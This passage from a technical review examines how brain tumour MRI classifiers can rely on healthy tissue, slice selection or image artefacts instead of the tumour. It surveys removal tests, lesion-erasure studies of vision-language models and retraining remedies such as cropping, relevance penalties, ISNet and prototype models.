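| Either one | Stays high | Stays high |
| Both together | Falls | Falls |

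The earlier meningioma example, in which the classifier could use either the tumour or the skull, belongs in the third row. A developer who ran only the test that hides the tumour would think the classifier didn't use it, and one who ran only the test that hides everything else would see nothing wrong. The fourth row is ambiguous because the classifier may rely on the tumour's position relative to the skull, as a radiologist would, or it may fail on any image that is mostly black.

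A third design reduces the brain to a white silhouette on a black background, which leaves its size and shape but no tissue. A fourth design swaps backgrounds. For example, the developer cuts out a meningioma and pastes it over the glioma in another patient's slice, so that the tumour and the rest of the head now indicate different classes. If the classifier predicts meningioma, it relied on the tumour, and if it predicts glioma, it relied on the rest of the head.

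As in the swap test, the pasted patch may not match its new surroundings. A pituitary tumour pasted into the frontal lobe also loses its usual location, which is legitimate evidence of its type. A sensible control is to paste in a tumour of the same type, in the same place, from a different patient. If accuracy falls there too, the pasting is at least part of the cause.

In all four designs, the developer should compare the answers image by image. Suppose blacking out the background in 1,000 slices makes 30 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but at least 55 answers change.

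### High accuracy with no information about the tumour

The best-known removal result for brain tumours is in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (2022). Wallis and Buvat report classifying tumours with high accuracy in several experiments that used no information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to a bias introduced when radiologists selected the two-dimensional slices, and add that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned it.

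A radiologist who picks slices for a tumour dataset naturally picks ones that show the tumour well, so the height of the slice in the head depends on where the tumour is. The healthy anatomy in the slice shows that height. Horizontal slices through a pituitary tumour are low in the head and often include the eye sockets. Slices through a glioma can come from almost any height.

As a made-up example of how much this could help, suppose the three tumour types are equally common, and the eye sockets appear in 90% of the pituitary slices, 30% of the meningioma slices and 20% of the glioma slices. A classifier that answers "pituitary tumour" whenever it detects eye sockets will be right in 64% of those cases without using any tumour pixels. Other landmarks would help further, as would the viewing plane if radiologists preferred a side view for one type of tumour.

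The scan itself shows the tumour's position, but eye sockets in a single slice are evidence about the tumour only because someone who had already found it chose that slice. A full hospital scan includes the eye sockets for nearly every patient, so their presence there gives no information about the tumour. If a radiologist has to choose the slice before the classifier can run, part of the classifier's accuracy comes from the radiologist's work.

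In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three older vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on brain tumour scans from 200 people. Average accuracy over three diagnostic questions varied with how the slices were chosen, from 55.9% on slices chosen by radiologists to 38.8% on slices chosen by an algorithm and 10.8% on random slices. Random slices often miss the tumour, which explains much of this gap without any hidden bias. But 10.8% is also well below the average of about 33% expected from random guessing, since one question was yes or no, one had seven tumour categories and one had three possible answers. The models probably gave no usable answer for many of the random slices.

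A developer can check for slice-selection bias by training a simple model only on each slice's height in the head and its viewing plane. If that model predicts the tumour type well, the choice of slices is correlated with tumour type. Removing the bias requires full scans. Figshare contains only the selected slices, but BraTS contains whole volumes, so a developer using BraTS can take slices from the same heights for each class and measure how much accuracy drops.

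### What the data allow and what a classifier uses

Wallis and Buvat's result shows that a classifier could score highly on the dataset without the tumour, but it does not establish that the published classifiers work this way. A removal test shows what an existing classifier uses only if that classifier is run on the altered images, because training a new one on them tests whether the images contain enough information to predict the class.

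Asare ran two tests on the merged Kaggle set. In the first, the six networks from Asare's heatmap comparison, all trained on full images, classified images with either the background or the brain blacked out. Two of the six were built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. For the second test, Asare trained new, much simpler models on images with the brain blacked out. These models applied logistic regression to features from three pretrained networks that had never been adapted to the task.

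| Classifiers | Visible in the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained on full images | Brain only | 0.4 to 1.3 points below full images |
| Six trained on full images | Background only | 25.8% to 40.3% |
| Simple models trained on backgrounds | Background only | 84.1% to 88.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. So the backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class, but the six classifiers barely needed it. Someone who saw only the last row might have concluded that classifiers trained on this dataset rely on the background, which is not true of these six.

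The source of the information in the background is less clear. Asare matched the images to their original collections and found that 391 of the 400 "no tumour" test images came from Br35H, compared with 96 of the 1,200 tumour images. A model that only recognised Br35H, and guessed among the three tumour types for everything else, would score about 47%. The simple models reached 84%, so they must also have told the tumour types apart. Slice selection could explain this, because the scalp, face and neck around the brain show the slice's height and plane. Duplicates probably also helped, because only 773 of the 1,600 test images had neither a near-duplicate nor a known patient in common with the training folder.

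The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks. An image with no brain is unlike anything in the six classifiers' training data, so they might do badly on it even if they used the background in ordinary scans. The first row is more convincing, since a brain on a black background looks fairly normal and accuracy hardly changed. But it shows only that the classifiers could work without the background, and they may still have used it when present. Neither row shows whether the classifiers used healthy brain tissue, because Asare's masks covered the whole brain and not just the tumour.

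Training new classifiers on slices without the tumour is most informative when they fail. If several networks can't beat guessing, the remaining tissue probably has no shortcut that a similar network could learn. If they do beat guessing, the developer still has to test whether the original classifier relies on that tissue.

### What a blacked-out patch gives away

Blacking out a tumour removes its brightness and texture but leaves a hole with the same size, shape and position. A network trained on such slices could learn that a small hole above the sphenoid sinus means a pituitary tumour, and that a smooth hole against the skull means a meningioma. The network would do much better than guessing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it was using the healthy tissue.

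The simplest check is to train the same network on the masks alone, as white shapes on black. If accuracy is 80% with the masks and 82% with the slices that have the tumour cut out, the surrounding tissue has added very little.

Covering every tumour with a circle of the same size hides its size and shape, but not its position. To hide the position too, a developer can make three holes in every slice. A glioma slice gets one hole over the glioma, one copied from a randomly chosen meningioma patient and one copied from a patient with a pituitary tumour. Meningioma and pituitary slices are treated the same way, and healthy slices get one hole copied from each tumour type. Every slice then has one hole of each kind, so the pattern of holes no longer predicts the class. The copied holes have to come from slices in the same viewing plane, or some will miss the brain. Three holes also hide more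 healthy tissue than one, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the tumour.

Testing an existing classifier is easier, because the control can be a hole of the same shape elsewhere in the same brain. If that hole lowers accuracy as much as the one over the tumour, the classifier is probably reacting to the hole itself.

### Erasing the tumour with realistic tissue

A more convincing edit replaces the tumour with something that looks like normal tissue. Inpainting can do this by filling the gap using the surrounding image and what a model has learned about images in general. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used inpainting to test nine commercial models on five public sources, including one with brain MRI scans of gliomas.

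For each image with a lesion, they widened the expert's outline by 5 pixels and filled the area by inpainting. They also made a control edit, using the same software to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion alone. Each model then had to say whether the lesion was there. The researchers counted it as denied if the model answered that it was absent or declined to decide, and calculated an "evidence sensitivity gap":

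$$\mathrm{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

Suppose a model answers "absent" for 70% of images in which the tumour has been erased and 10% of control-edited images, in which the tumour remains. Its score is the gap between these rates, 0.60. A model that always reports a tumour scores 0. A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing also scores 0, because it gives that answer after both edits. The same score works for an ordinary classifier with a "no tumour" class.

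The nine models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still had a lesion. They also reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the 219 images from which the software had erased it, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. These figures pool all the image types. Gurram and colleagues separated the results by image type for three of the models, and each reported at least 31% of erased lesions in every type, including MRI. When a question asked only whether there was an abnormality, "yes" could be correct if the image showed another one. But the models still reported 38% to 54% of erased lesions when the question named the finding.

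A simpler test would have missed this. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the models reported a lesion. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about three-dimensional brain scans, has a similar check that requires a model's accuracy to fall towards chance when the image is withheld. Passing shows that a model uses the image, but it could be using the tissue around the tumour.

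The erasures were not always complete. A radiologist who did not know which images were edited still saw the finding in 13 of 29 erased brain, breast and chest images, compared with 5 of 29 images that had never contained a lesion. A model that reports a tumour in an incompletely erased image may be right. Gurram and colleagues separately analysed the 20 erasures that a specialist had accepted, including some colonoscopy images, and the models still reported 43% of the erased lesions (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). So incomplete erasure does not explain the whole effect, although 20 images is a small sample and few of them can have been brain scans.

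Results on edited images may also fail to carry over to ordinary ones. The researchers trained a small model on images edited in this way, and it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as still present. But it did no better than the model they had started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in only one frame. For brain tumours, the nearest equivalent to these unedited pairs is slices through the tumour and tumour-free slices from the same scan. The slices come from different heights, so a classifier could tell them apart by their anatomy.

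### How much of the surroundings to hide

The size of the hidden region affects what the test measures. A mask drawn tightly around a meningioma leaves the swelling and dural tail visible, so a classifier that still answers correctly may be using real signs of the tumour. The area that needs hiding also depends on the type of scan. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) covers patients with glioblastoma or brain metastases and counts both tumour and swelling as essential evidence. In a typical patient, experts marked such evidence on 39% of contrast-enhanced slices but 55% of T2-weighted slices. A mask based only on the contrast-enhanced tumour would leave much of the visible disease uncovered on T2.

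Widening the hidden region in steps helps narrow down what the classifier is using. If accuracy stays high with a tight mask but drops sharply when the mask extends 4 mm further, the classifier was probably using the tumour's edge or the tissue right next to it. If accuracy is still high with a 16 mm margin, swelling is a less likely explanation, particularly for small tumours, and slice selection or traces of the source are more likely.

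Tissue around the tumour can be legitimately useful to a classifier, as the gain from a 4 mm rim in the 2015 study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggests. In *Prediction of glioma-subtypes*, Ali, Gu and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with a CNN that predicted either whether a glioma had lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 (1p/19q codeletion) or whether it had a mutation in an IDH gene. They trained and tested the CNN once on tumours cut out along an expert's outline, and once on tumours inside a tight, hand-drawn ellipse.

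| Genetic feature | Patients | Accuracy with expert outline | Accuracy with ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p/19q codeletion | 75 | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| IDH mutation | 167 | 82.7% | 79.5% |

If each ellipse contained the whole tumour, the overlap figures in the paper imply that roughly 30% of the ellipse's area was other tissue. Ali and colleagues believe that this tissue provides some useful information, and cite the Cheng study in support. Their own results don't show this, since accuracy was about 3 points lower with the ellipse. That drop is only slightly larger than the typical variation between training runs, so the extra tissue probably did little harm.

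The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cheng's classifier had to separate three kinds of tumour that tend to grow next to different structures, whereas all of Ali's patients had gliomas, so the neighbouring anatomy was probably less informative.

### Reducing the brain to its outline

The most thorough experiments with outlines come from research on Alzheimer's disease. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. They made eight versions of every scan, with or without the skull and in normal greys or black and white. For the black-and-white versions, they set a brightness threshold as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. They trained new three-dimensional CNNs on each version, up to 30 times,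 keeping all of a person's scans in the same part of the data split.

| Version of the scan | Accuracy with the skull | Accuracy without the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Normal greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

After the skull was removed, removing all the shades of grey lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The networks therefore gained little from the contrast between grey and white matter, which Alzheimer's disease alters, beyond what they could get from shape. Removing the skull raised accuracy by more than 10 points on the normal scans. LRP heatmaps highlighted the brain contour created by skull-stripping, and the researchers conclude that the networks used it as a shortcut.

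The accuracies alone don't prove this. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a black-and-white image can still show that. The researchers chose the thresholds to preserve the pattern of shrinkage. They also trained new networks for each version, so the table shows how well a network can classify those images, not what the network trained on normal greys relied on. The heatmaps provide some of that evidence. With the skull removed, the maps for black-and-white scans had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for normal greys, so the networks seem to have relied on some of the same areas.

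Wargnier Dauchelle and colleagues took the opposite approach, removing differences in brain shape and keeping the tissue. They first showed that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases, even when shape should have no clinical relevance. Standard scan alignment is affine, meaning it shifts, rotates, stretches or slants the whole brain at once. They added a deformable step that bends each brain locally until its contour matches the others, and report that brain shape then no longer affected the classification.

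However, Tinauer's team had also used deformable alignment, and their networks still picked up the contour. This may be because Tinauer's team aligned the scans to a standard brain in general, whereas Wargnier Dauchelle and colleagues specifically matched the contours. Anyone using this remedy can check it by training a network on the aligned outlines alone. If the remedy worked, that network should do no better than guessing.

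Neither study is about brain tumours, and the results may not transfer. A large tumour can push the brain out of shape, so the outline may contain real evidence of the tumour, and warping the brain to a standard shape could remove that evidence or distort the tumour. But a developer could easily create the shortcut by accident by combining skull-stripped glioma scans from BraTS with healthy scans stripped by different software. The two programs may cut along slightly different lines, and a classifier could then separate the classes by the outline alone.

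### Removing the face

Hospitals and archives sometimes remove the face from a head scan before sharing it, so that nobody can reconstruct what the patient looked like. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects the three vision-language models. Their experiment also tested the effect of removing tissue that has little to do with most brain tumours, although it was not designed for that purpose.

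Average accuracy on the slices that radiologists had chosen was 55.9% with the original scans. It fell to 52.8% when the program PyDeface removed the face, and to 50.3% when QuickShear did. Accuracy was 55.1% with a third program, mri_reface, which replaced the face with an average one.

The first two drops do not prove that the models relied on the face, because QuickShear also damaged other anatomy, sometimes including the brain, in 5% to 8% of scans, and PyDeface did so in 3% to 4%. The result with the average face suggests that the models hardly used the patient's own features, and that accuracy fell because tissue was missing or the image looked unfamiliar. Even this is tentative, because the standard deviations were 7 to 8 points.

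The result was less reassuring for the slices chosen by the algorithm, where accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.7% even with the average face. But the algorithm chose slices again after each program had altered the scan, and it did not always choose the same ones, so some of the loss may come from testing on different slices.

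## Retraining a classifier to use the tumour

If removal tests show that a classifier relies on healthy tissue, its developer has to change the images or the training method and retrain it. The five common remedies differ in whether someone has to outline the tumours and whether the classifier still needs those outlines once it is in use.

| Remedy | Tumour outlines in training | Tumour outlines in use | Main risk |
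|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data | No | No | Clues that nobody noticed remain |
| Crop to the tumour | Yes | Yes | The classifier loses the tumour's position |
| Segment first | Yes | Software draws them | The classifier never receives a tumour that the software misses |
| Penalise relevance outside the tumour | Yes | No | The heatmap may change more than the classifier does |
| Build a model that shows its evidence | No | No | The evidence may still lie outside the tumour |

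### Fixing the data

Starting with the data makes sense because the other remedies train on the same images. Taking every class from the same hospitals, or choosing slices at the same heights for each class, removes a clue that a classifier trained on those images could use instead of the tumour. These changes don't require tumour outlines, but they only address clues the developer has found.

Sometimes a routine processing step causes the fault. *AI-Based Glioma Grading for a Trustworthy Diagnosis* (Pitarch, Ribas and Vellido, 2023) describes an experiment by Pereira and colleagues, whose glioma classifier relied on the border of the brain. The team had standardised each scan by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, both calculated over the whole image. When they calculated them over the brain alone, the classifier relied on the tumour and performed better.

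A likely reason is that whole-image averages depend on how much black background surrounds the brain. For example, a simplified scan might have a brightness of 100 in every brain pixel and 0 in the background. If the brain fills 40% of the image, standardising gives the background a value of −0.82 and the brain 1.22. If the brain fills 30%, the values are −0.65 and 1.53. The size of the brain therefore affects the value of every pixel and the contrast at the brain's edge.

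### Cropping and segmenting

Cropping removes most of the healthy tissue before training. Pitarch and colleagues compared cropped images with whole-brain images from 1,125 glioma patients in three public collections. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate grades 2 and 3 from grade 4, using the slice with the largest tumour area from each patient. For the cropped version, they drew a box around the tumour mask and resized its contents to 128 by 128 pixels.

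Cropping raised accuracy on the test patients from 74.1% to 83.7%. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.819 to 0.910. Adding augmentation to the cropping raised accuracy to 88.3% and the AUC to 0.932.

Cropping probably produced these gains by enlarging the tumour and leaving out irrelevant tissue, which made the task easier. The gains do not show that cropping removed a shortcut. The test patients came from the same three collections as the training patients, so a shortcut in the healthy tissue should have helped the whole-brain classifier.

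A classifier trained on cropped images needs a box around the tumour for every new patient, so a radiologist or another program has to find the tumour first. Cropping and resizing hide the tumour's position and true size, but they keep any trace of the image's source that covers the whole image, such as blur. A slice without a tumour has nothing to crop around, so cropping suits a classifier that names or grades a known tumour better than one that detects tumours.

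A segment-first pipeline finds the relevant region automatically. One network outlines it, software erases everything else, and a second network classifies what is left. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) tested this on chest X-rays, keeping only the lungs. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the pipeline scored 0.645 at telling COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs apart, compared with 0.546 for an ordinary classifier. For tuberculosis, the pipeline scored only slightly higher, at 0.576 compared with 0.566.

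Bassi and colleagues warn that the second network may learn from the shape of the region that remains after segmentation. Its COVID-19 score also fell to 0.217 when they gave it whole X-rays, so it still needs the first network to segment each new image after training.

*Virtual Biopsy for Intracranial Tumors Diagnosis on MRI* (2026) describes a pipeline that roughly locates the tumour on a brain scan, refines the location and then classifies the tumour. The researchers tested it on 249 patients with four types of tumour. Clinicians who reviewed the heatmaps agreed that they matched the tumours and the surrounding swelling. Their agreement is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to what the classifier used.

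Another option is to keep the whole scan and add the tumour outline as an extra input. *Large-Scale Pre-training Enables Multimodal AI Differentiation of Radiation Necrosis* (2025) uses this approach to distinguish a growing brain metastasis from radiation damage. In the examples with small lesions next to bright normal structures, only the model that received the outlines had attention maps centred on the lesion. Because the input still includes the surrounding tissue, the classifier can still use it.

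### Dividing the loss by the tumour share

A developer can also change the training loss to penalise relevance outside the tumour. This requires tumour outlines for the training images but not for new patients. Šefčík and Benesova tried this on their classifier of low-grade and high-grade gliomas, after finding that the classifier relied on areas unrelated to the tumours.

They used BraTS scans from 260 patients with high-grade gliomas and 76 with low-grade ones. They took the slices with the most tumour from each scan, using more slices per patient from the low-grade group to balance the two classes. Each slice combined T1, T2 and FLAIR images. The network was small, with four convolutional layers and two final layers that combined their output.

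Their loss divides the usual cross-entropy, $C$, by a power of the tumour share, $s$:

$$L=\frac{C}{s^{p}}$$

Setting $p$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger $p$ gives a stronger penalty. For each training slice, they ran LRP backwards from the score for the correct grade and counted only positive relevance.

For example, if the classifier gives a slice's correct grade a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is 0.105. With $p=1$, the loss is 0.48 if the tumour share is 0.22, and 0.16 if the share is 0.65. With $p=3$, the same shares give losses of 9.9 and 0.38, so moving relevance into the tumour reduces the loss much more.

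| Training loss | Accuracy | F1 score | Tumour share, low-grade | Tumour share, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($p=0$) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Mild penalty ($p=1$) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Stronger penalty ($p=2$) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Strongest penalty ($p=3$) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The tumour's share of relevance rose with every increase in the penalty, but accuracy did not. With $p=2$, the share for high-grade tumours was almost three times its original value, but accuracy had fallen back to 0.72. Even the rise to 0.79 is uncertain, because Šefčík and Benesova give one result for each setting, without repeat runs or a margin of error. They also don't report whether they kept each patient's slices together when they split the data.

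In a second experiment, they trained a network designed by Banerjee, Mitra and colleagues, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with the mild penalty. The penalised version was more accurate in the early rounds of training, but the two were similarly accurate after all 20. The penalised version's tumour share started much higher than the ordinary version's and then fell, but was still higher on average.

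Šefčík and Benesova suggest that cross-entropy came to dominate the penalty in the later rounds. The formula makes this likely, because as the classifier becomes more confident, $C$ approaches zero, and so does the whole loss, almost regardless of the tumour share. Suppose a shortcut gives the correct grade a probability of 99.9%, with only 5% of the relevance in the tumour. With $p=1$, the loss is about 0.02. A slice with 65% of the relevance in the tumour and a probability of 90% has a higher loss, 0.16, so training would favour the shortcut.

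The formula also fails for healthy slices. They have no tumour, so $s$ is always zero and the loss is undefined. A classifier with a "no tumour" class needs a different rule for those images.

### How a heatmap can improve without the classifier

If the loss includes a heatmap, training can lower the loss by changing how the network's evidence appears in that heatmap. Bassi and colleagues explain how this can happen when the heatmap penalty covers only one class. A clue in the background can raise the score of the correct class, which the penalty discourages, or lower the scores of the other classes, which has the same effect on the answer.

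Here is a made-up example for a high-grade glioma, in which a clue in the healthy tissue is worth 4 points and the tumour is worth 1:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade score from the tumour | 1 | 1 |
| High-grade score from healthy tissue | 4 | 0 |
| Low-grade score from healthy tissue | 0 | −4 |
| Probability of high-grade | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Tumour share in the high-grade heatmap | 0.20 | 1.00 |

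The heatmap can go from poor to perfect while the classifier depends on the healthy tissue exactly as much as before. The loss that Šefčík and Benesova used allows this because it is computed only from the correct grade's heatmap and leaves out negative relevance. Their results contain no evidence that this happened. They could have checked by hiding the tumour, or the healthy tissue, and comparing how the predictions of the ordinary and retrained classifiers changed.

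Bassi and colleagues designed their own method, ISNet, to close this gap. It makes an LRP heatmap for every class and penalises both positive and negative relevance in the background. It measures background relevance relative to the average in the region of interest, so shrinking the whole heatmap doesn't help. A further term keeps the total relevance in that region within a normal range. The combined heatmap penalty, $H$, is added to the cross-entropy:

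$$L=(1-P)\,C+P\,H$$

$P$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the penalty. Because the method adds the penalty instead of dividing by a share, the penalty still matters when the classifier is confident and $C$ is close to zero.

To test the method, they added shapes to the backgrounds of dog photographs. In the training photographs, each of three breeds always appeared with its own shape. They then tested the classifiers on photographs with the same shape as in training, with no shape, and with another breed's shape. The table gives the F1 scores for these tests and for X-rays from outside hospitals.

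| Classifier | Dogs, same shapes | Dogs, no shapes | Dogs, wrong shapes | COVID-19 | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Attention module, no masks | 0.956 | 0.214 | 0.019 | 0.356 | 0.613 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.466 | 0.599 |
| Segment-first | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.645 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.773 | 0.738 |

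The shapes did not affect ISNet or the segment-first pipeline. When the shapes indicated the wrong class, the classifier with a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps did almost as badly as the ordinary one. Bassi and colleagues conclude that such a penalty can clear the background of the Grad-CAM maps while the background still affects the classifier's answer.

The tuberculosis experiment also shows why accuracy on data from the training sources is a poor way to choose a remedy. On test images from those sources, ISNet scored 0.974 and the ordinary classifier more than 0.985. On images from other sources, ISNet scored 0.738 and the ordinary classifier 0.566. The glioma study measured accuracy only on BraTS data, so its results don't show whether the penalty would have helped with patients from other hospitals.

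ISNet takes longer to train as the number of classes grows, because each class needs a heatmap, but once trained it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a follow-up, attributes the stable training of very deep networks to computing the heatmaps with the LRP rule that adds a small $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. Training on gradient-times-input heatmaps was less stable.

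### Better heatmaps and performance on new data

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether improving a heatmap improves the classifier, using two chest X-ray experiments with misleading clues built into the data. In the first, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and the pattern was reversed in the test images. The second linked pneumonia to the direction from which the X-ray was taken in the same way.

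They compared ordinary training with five ways of using masks, three of which appear in the table below. One shuffled the pixels outside the mask during training. Another, ActDiff, trained the network to produce similar internal features whether or not those pixels were shuffled. The third, GradMask, penalised gradients outside the mask. The IoU figures measure the overlap between the masks and heatmaps made by integrated gradients.

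| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), the best result of any method, but its heatmaps overlapped least with the masks. GradMask's heatmaps overlapped more than those from ordinary training, yet it did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between better heatmaps and better performance on the altered test data. They suggest that filters a network learns from inside the mask can also respond to features outside it, and no mask can remove a misleading clue inside it.

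Training with masks could also make a classifier worse. When the researchers removed the misleading pattern from the pneumonia data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for shuffled pixels. A developer who has no evidence of a shortcut may therefore worsen performance by correcting for one.

Results from 2026 are also mixed, and several come from other kinds of image:

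- For microscope slides of liver cancer, *Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) reports that training on tumour outlines concentrated attention on the tumour, while the F1 score slipped from 0.880 to 0.872.
- In everyday photographs, *Where Not to Learn* (2026) found that penalising evidence outside the regions people had marked improved both accuracy and the pointing test.
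- For industrial defects, *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) reports significantly better localisation in four of eight combinations of network and training data. One type of network, ConvNeXt-T, showed no consistent response.

The most relevant recent test on brain tumours is the Figshare experiment by Akter and colleagues, which used a different penalty. The penalty placed a larger share of the heatmap relevance inside the tumour, but the experiment gave no clear evidence that the heatmaps were more faithful.

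### Models built to show their evidence

Some researchers design the classifier so that a map of its evidence is part of the calculation. Wei, Tam and Tang (2023), in *MProtoNet*, did this for three-dimensional scans of 369 glioma patients from BraTS 2020. During training, their model learns prototypes, which are typical feature patterns for low-grade and high-grade tumours. For a new scan, the model uses an attention map to weight some regions more than others, then compares the weighted features with each prototype.

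Wei and colleagues measured activation precision, the proportion of the activation map that falls inside the tumour outline. MProtoNet scored 0.713, while a similar CNN with Grad-CAM scored 0.099. Their balanced accuracy was similar, at 0.858 and 0.865 respectively. The training used no tumour outlines. Most of the improvement in precision depended on a step that pushes high values in the attention map towards 1 and low values towards 0. Without this step, precision was only 0.204.

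The sharpened map determines which features reach the prototypes, so sharpening changes more than the map's appearance. The researchers tested the maps' faithfulness by removing the highlighted parts of the scan in order, with a lower score meaning a more faithful map. MProtoNet averaged 0.079 and the CNN 0.112, but this is weak evidence that MProtoNet's maps are more faithful, because results varied considerably between the five rounds of testing.

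Chatterjee, Yassin and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models*, started from networks that were designed to outline or reconstruct images and that produce full-size feature maps. During training, a pooling step keeps only the highest value in each map, and a final layer combines those values into class scores. To make a heatmap, the software skips the pooling and applies the final layer at every position. This method also needs only class labels.

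In a later revision, they compared their models with MProtoNet and two ordinary CNNs. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the heatmap's selected region and the mask, divided by the sum of their areas. The BraTS classes were low-grade, high-grade and tumour-free. The BraTS Dice scores are medians for correctly classified slices, after some clean-up of the selected regions.

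| Model | BraTS accuracy | BraTS Dice | Figshare accuracy | Figshare Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | – |
| ResNeXt50 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | – |
| MProtoNet | 0.97 | 0.121 | – | – |
| GP-UNet | 0.93 | 0.728 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| GP-ShuffleUNet | 0.94 | 0.720 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| GP-ReconResNet | 0.93 | 0.647 or 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

(GP-ReconResNet has two BraTS scores because the researchers tried two thresholds.)

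MProtoNet's low Dice score may be consistent with its high precision. A spot entirely inside the tumour has perfect precision, but if it covers only 6.5% of the tumour, its Dice score is about 0.12. The two studies also processed the scans and maps differently.

The gap between the datasets is harder to dismiss. On BraTS, GP-UNet's Dice score of 0.728 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.57, which is good for a model trained without tumour outlines. On Figshare, its IoU was 0.05. One possible reason is that the BraTS task included tumour-free slices, so the network had to learn what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue. Every Figshare slice contains a tumour, and a network can separate the three tumour types partly by their surroundings. GP-UNet's design alone was not enough to make the heatmaps fall on the tumour in Figshare.

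The heatmap also doesn't show exactly how the model reached its answer. Suppose two feature maps each cover three positions, with values of 3, 0 and 2 in one map and 0, 3 and 2 in the other, and the final layer adds them. The pooling step keeps only the highest value in each map, so the class score is 3 + 3 = 6. The heatmap values are 3, 3 and 4, so the third position is the brightest even though it contributed nothing to the score. Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they checked GP-ReconResNet with occlusion. In a high-grade example, the occlusion map was scattered and missed parts of the tumour that the model's own heatmap had marked as most important.

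Similar models have been tested less directly for localisation. Xie, Zaccagna and colleagues (2024), in *IMPA-Net*, built a prototype-based model that graded gliomas with 92.12% accuracy, and two radiologists judged 86% of its learned patterns to be medically valid. Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, added an attention module to a four-class classifier that reached 96.73% test accuracy. They judged its Grad-CAM maps by eye and left for future work both measuring the maps' overlap with tumour outlines and retraining the classifier without the module.

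An attention module of this kind learns from the class labels alone, so it can put more weight on a shortcut as easily as on a tumour. In the dog experiment, the network with an attention module but no masks scored highest when the shapes matched the breeds and lowest when they didn't.

### Keeping swelling and position

Training a classifier to use only the tumour can discard good evidence, such as swelling, a dural tail or the tumour's position. In the 2015 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, adding a 4 mm margin around the tumour raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points, which suggests that the loss could be large. They then divided the widened region into rings by distance from its edge and summarised each ring separately. Keeping the rim separate from the core in this way raised accuracy further, to between 87.5% and 91.3%.

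This is a good reason not to erase everything outside a tight outline. A mild penalty does much less damage. Šefčík and Benesova wanted the classifier to favour the tumour without being restricted to it, and in their most accurate version, 64% of the relevance was still elsewhere in the brain. A developer can also widen the mask by a few millimetres before calculating the penalty, or include the swelling, which BraTS marks separately from the rest of the tumour.

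Position is harder to handle because the landmarks that reveal it may be far from the tumour. One option is to give the classifier the tumour's coordinates as a separate input. The developer can then change the coordinates but not the image, and measure how much the classifier's answer depends on them.

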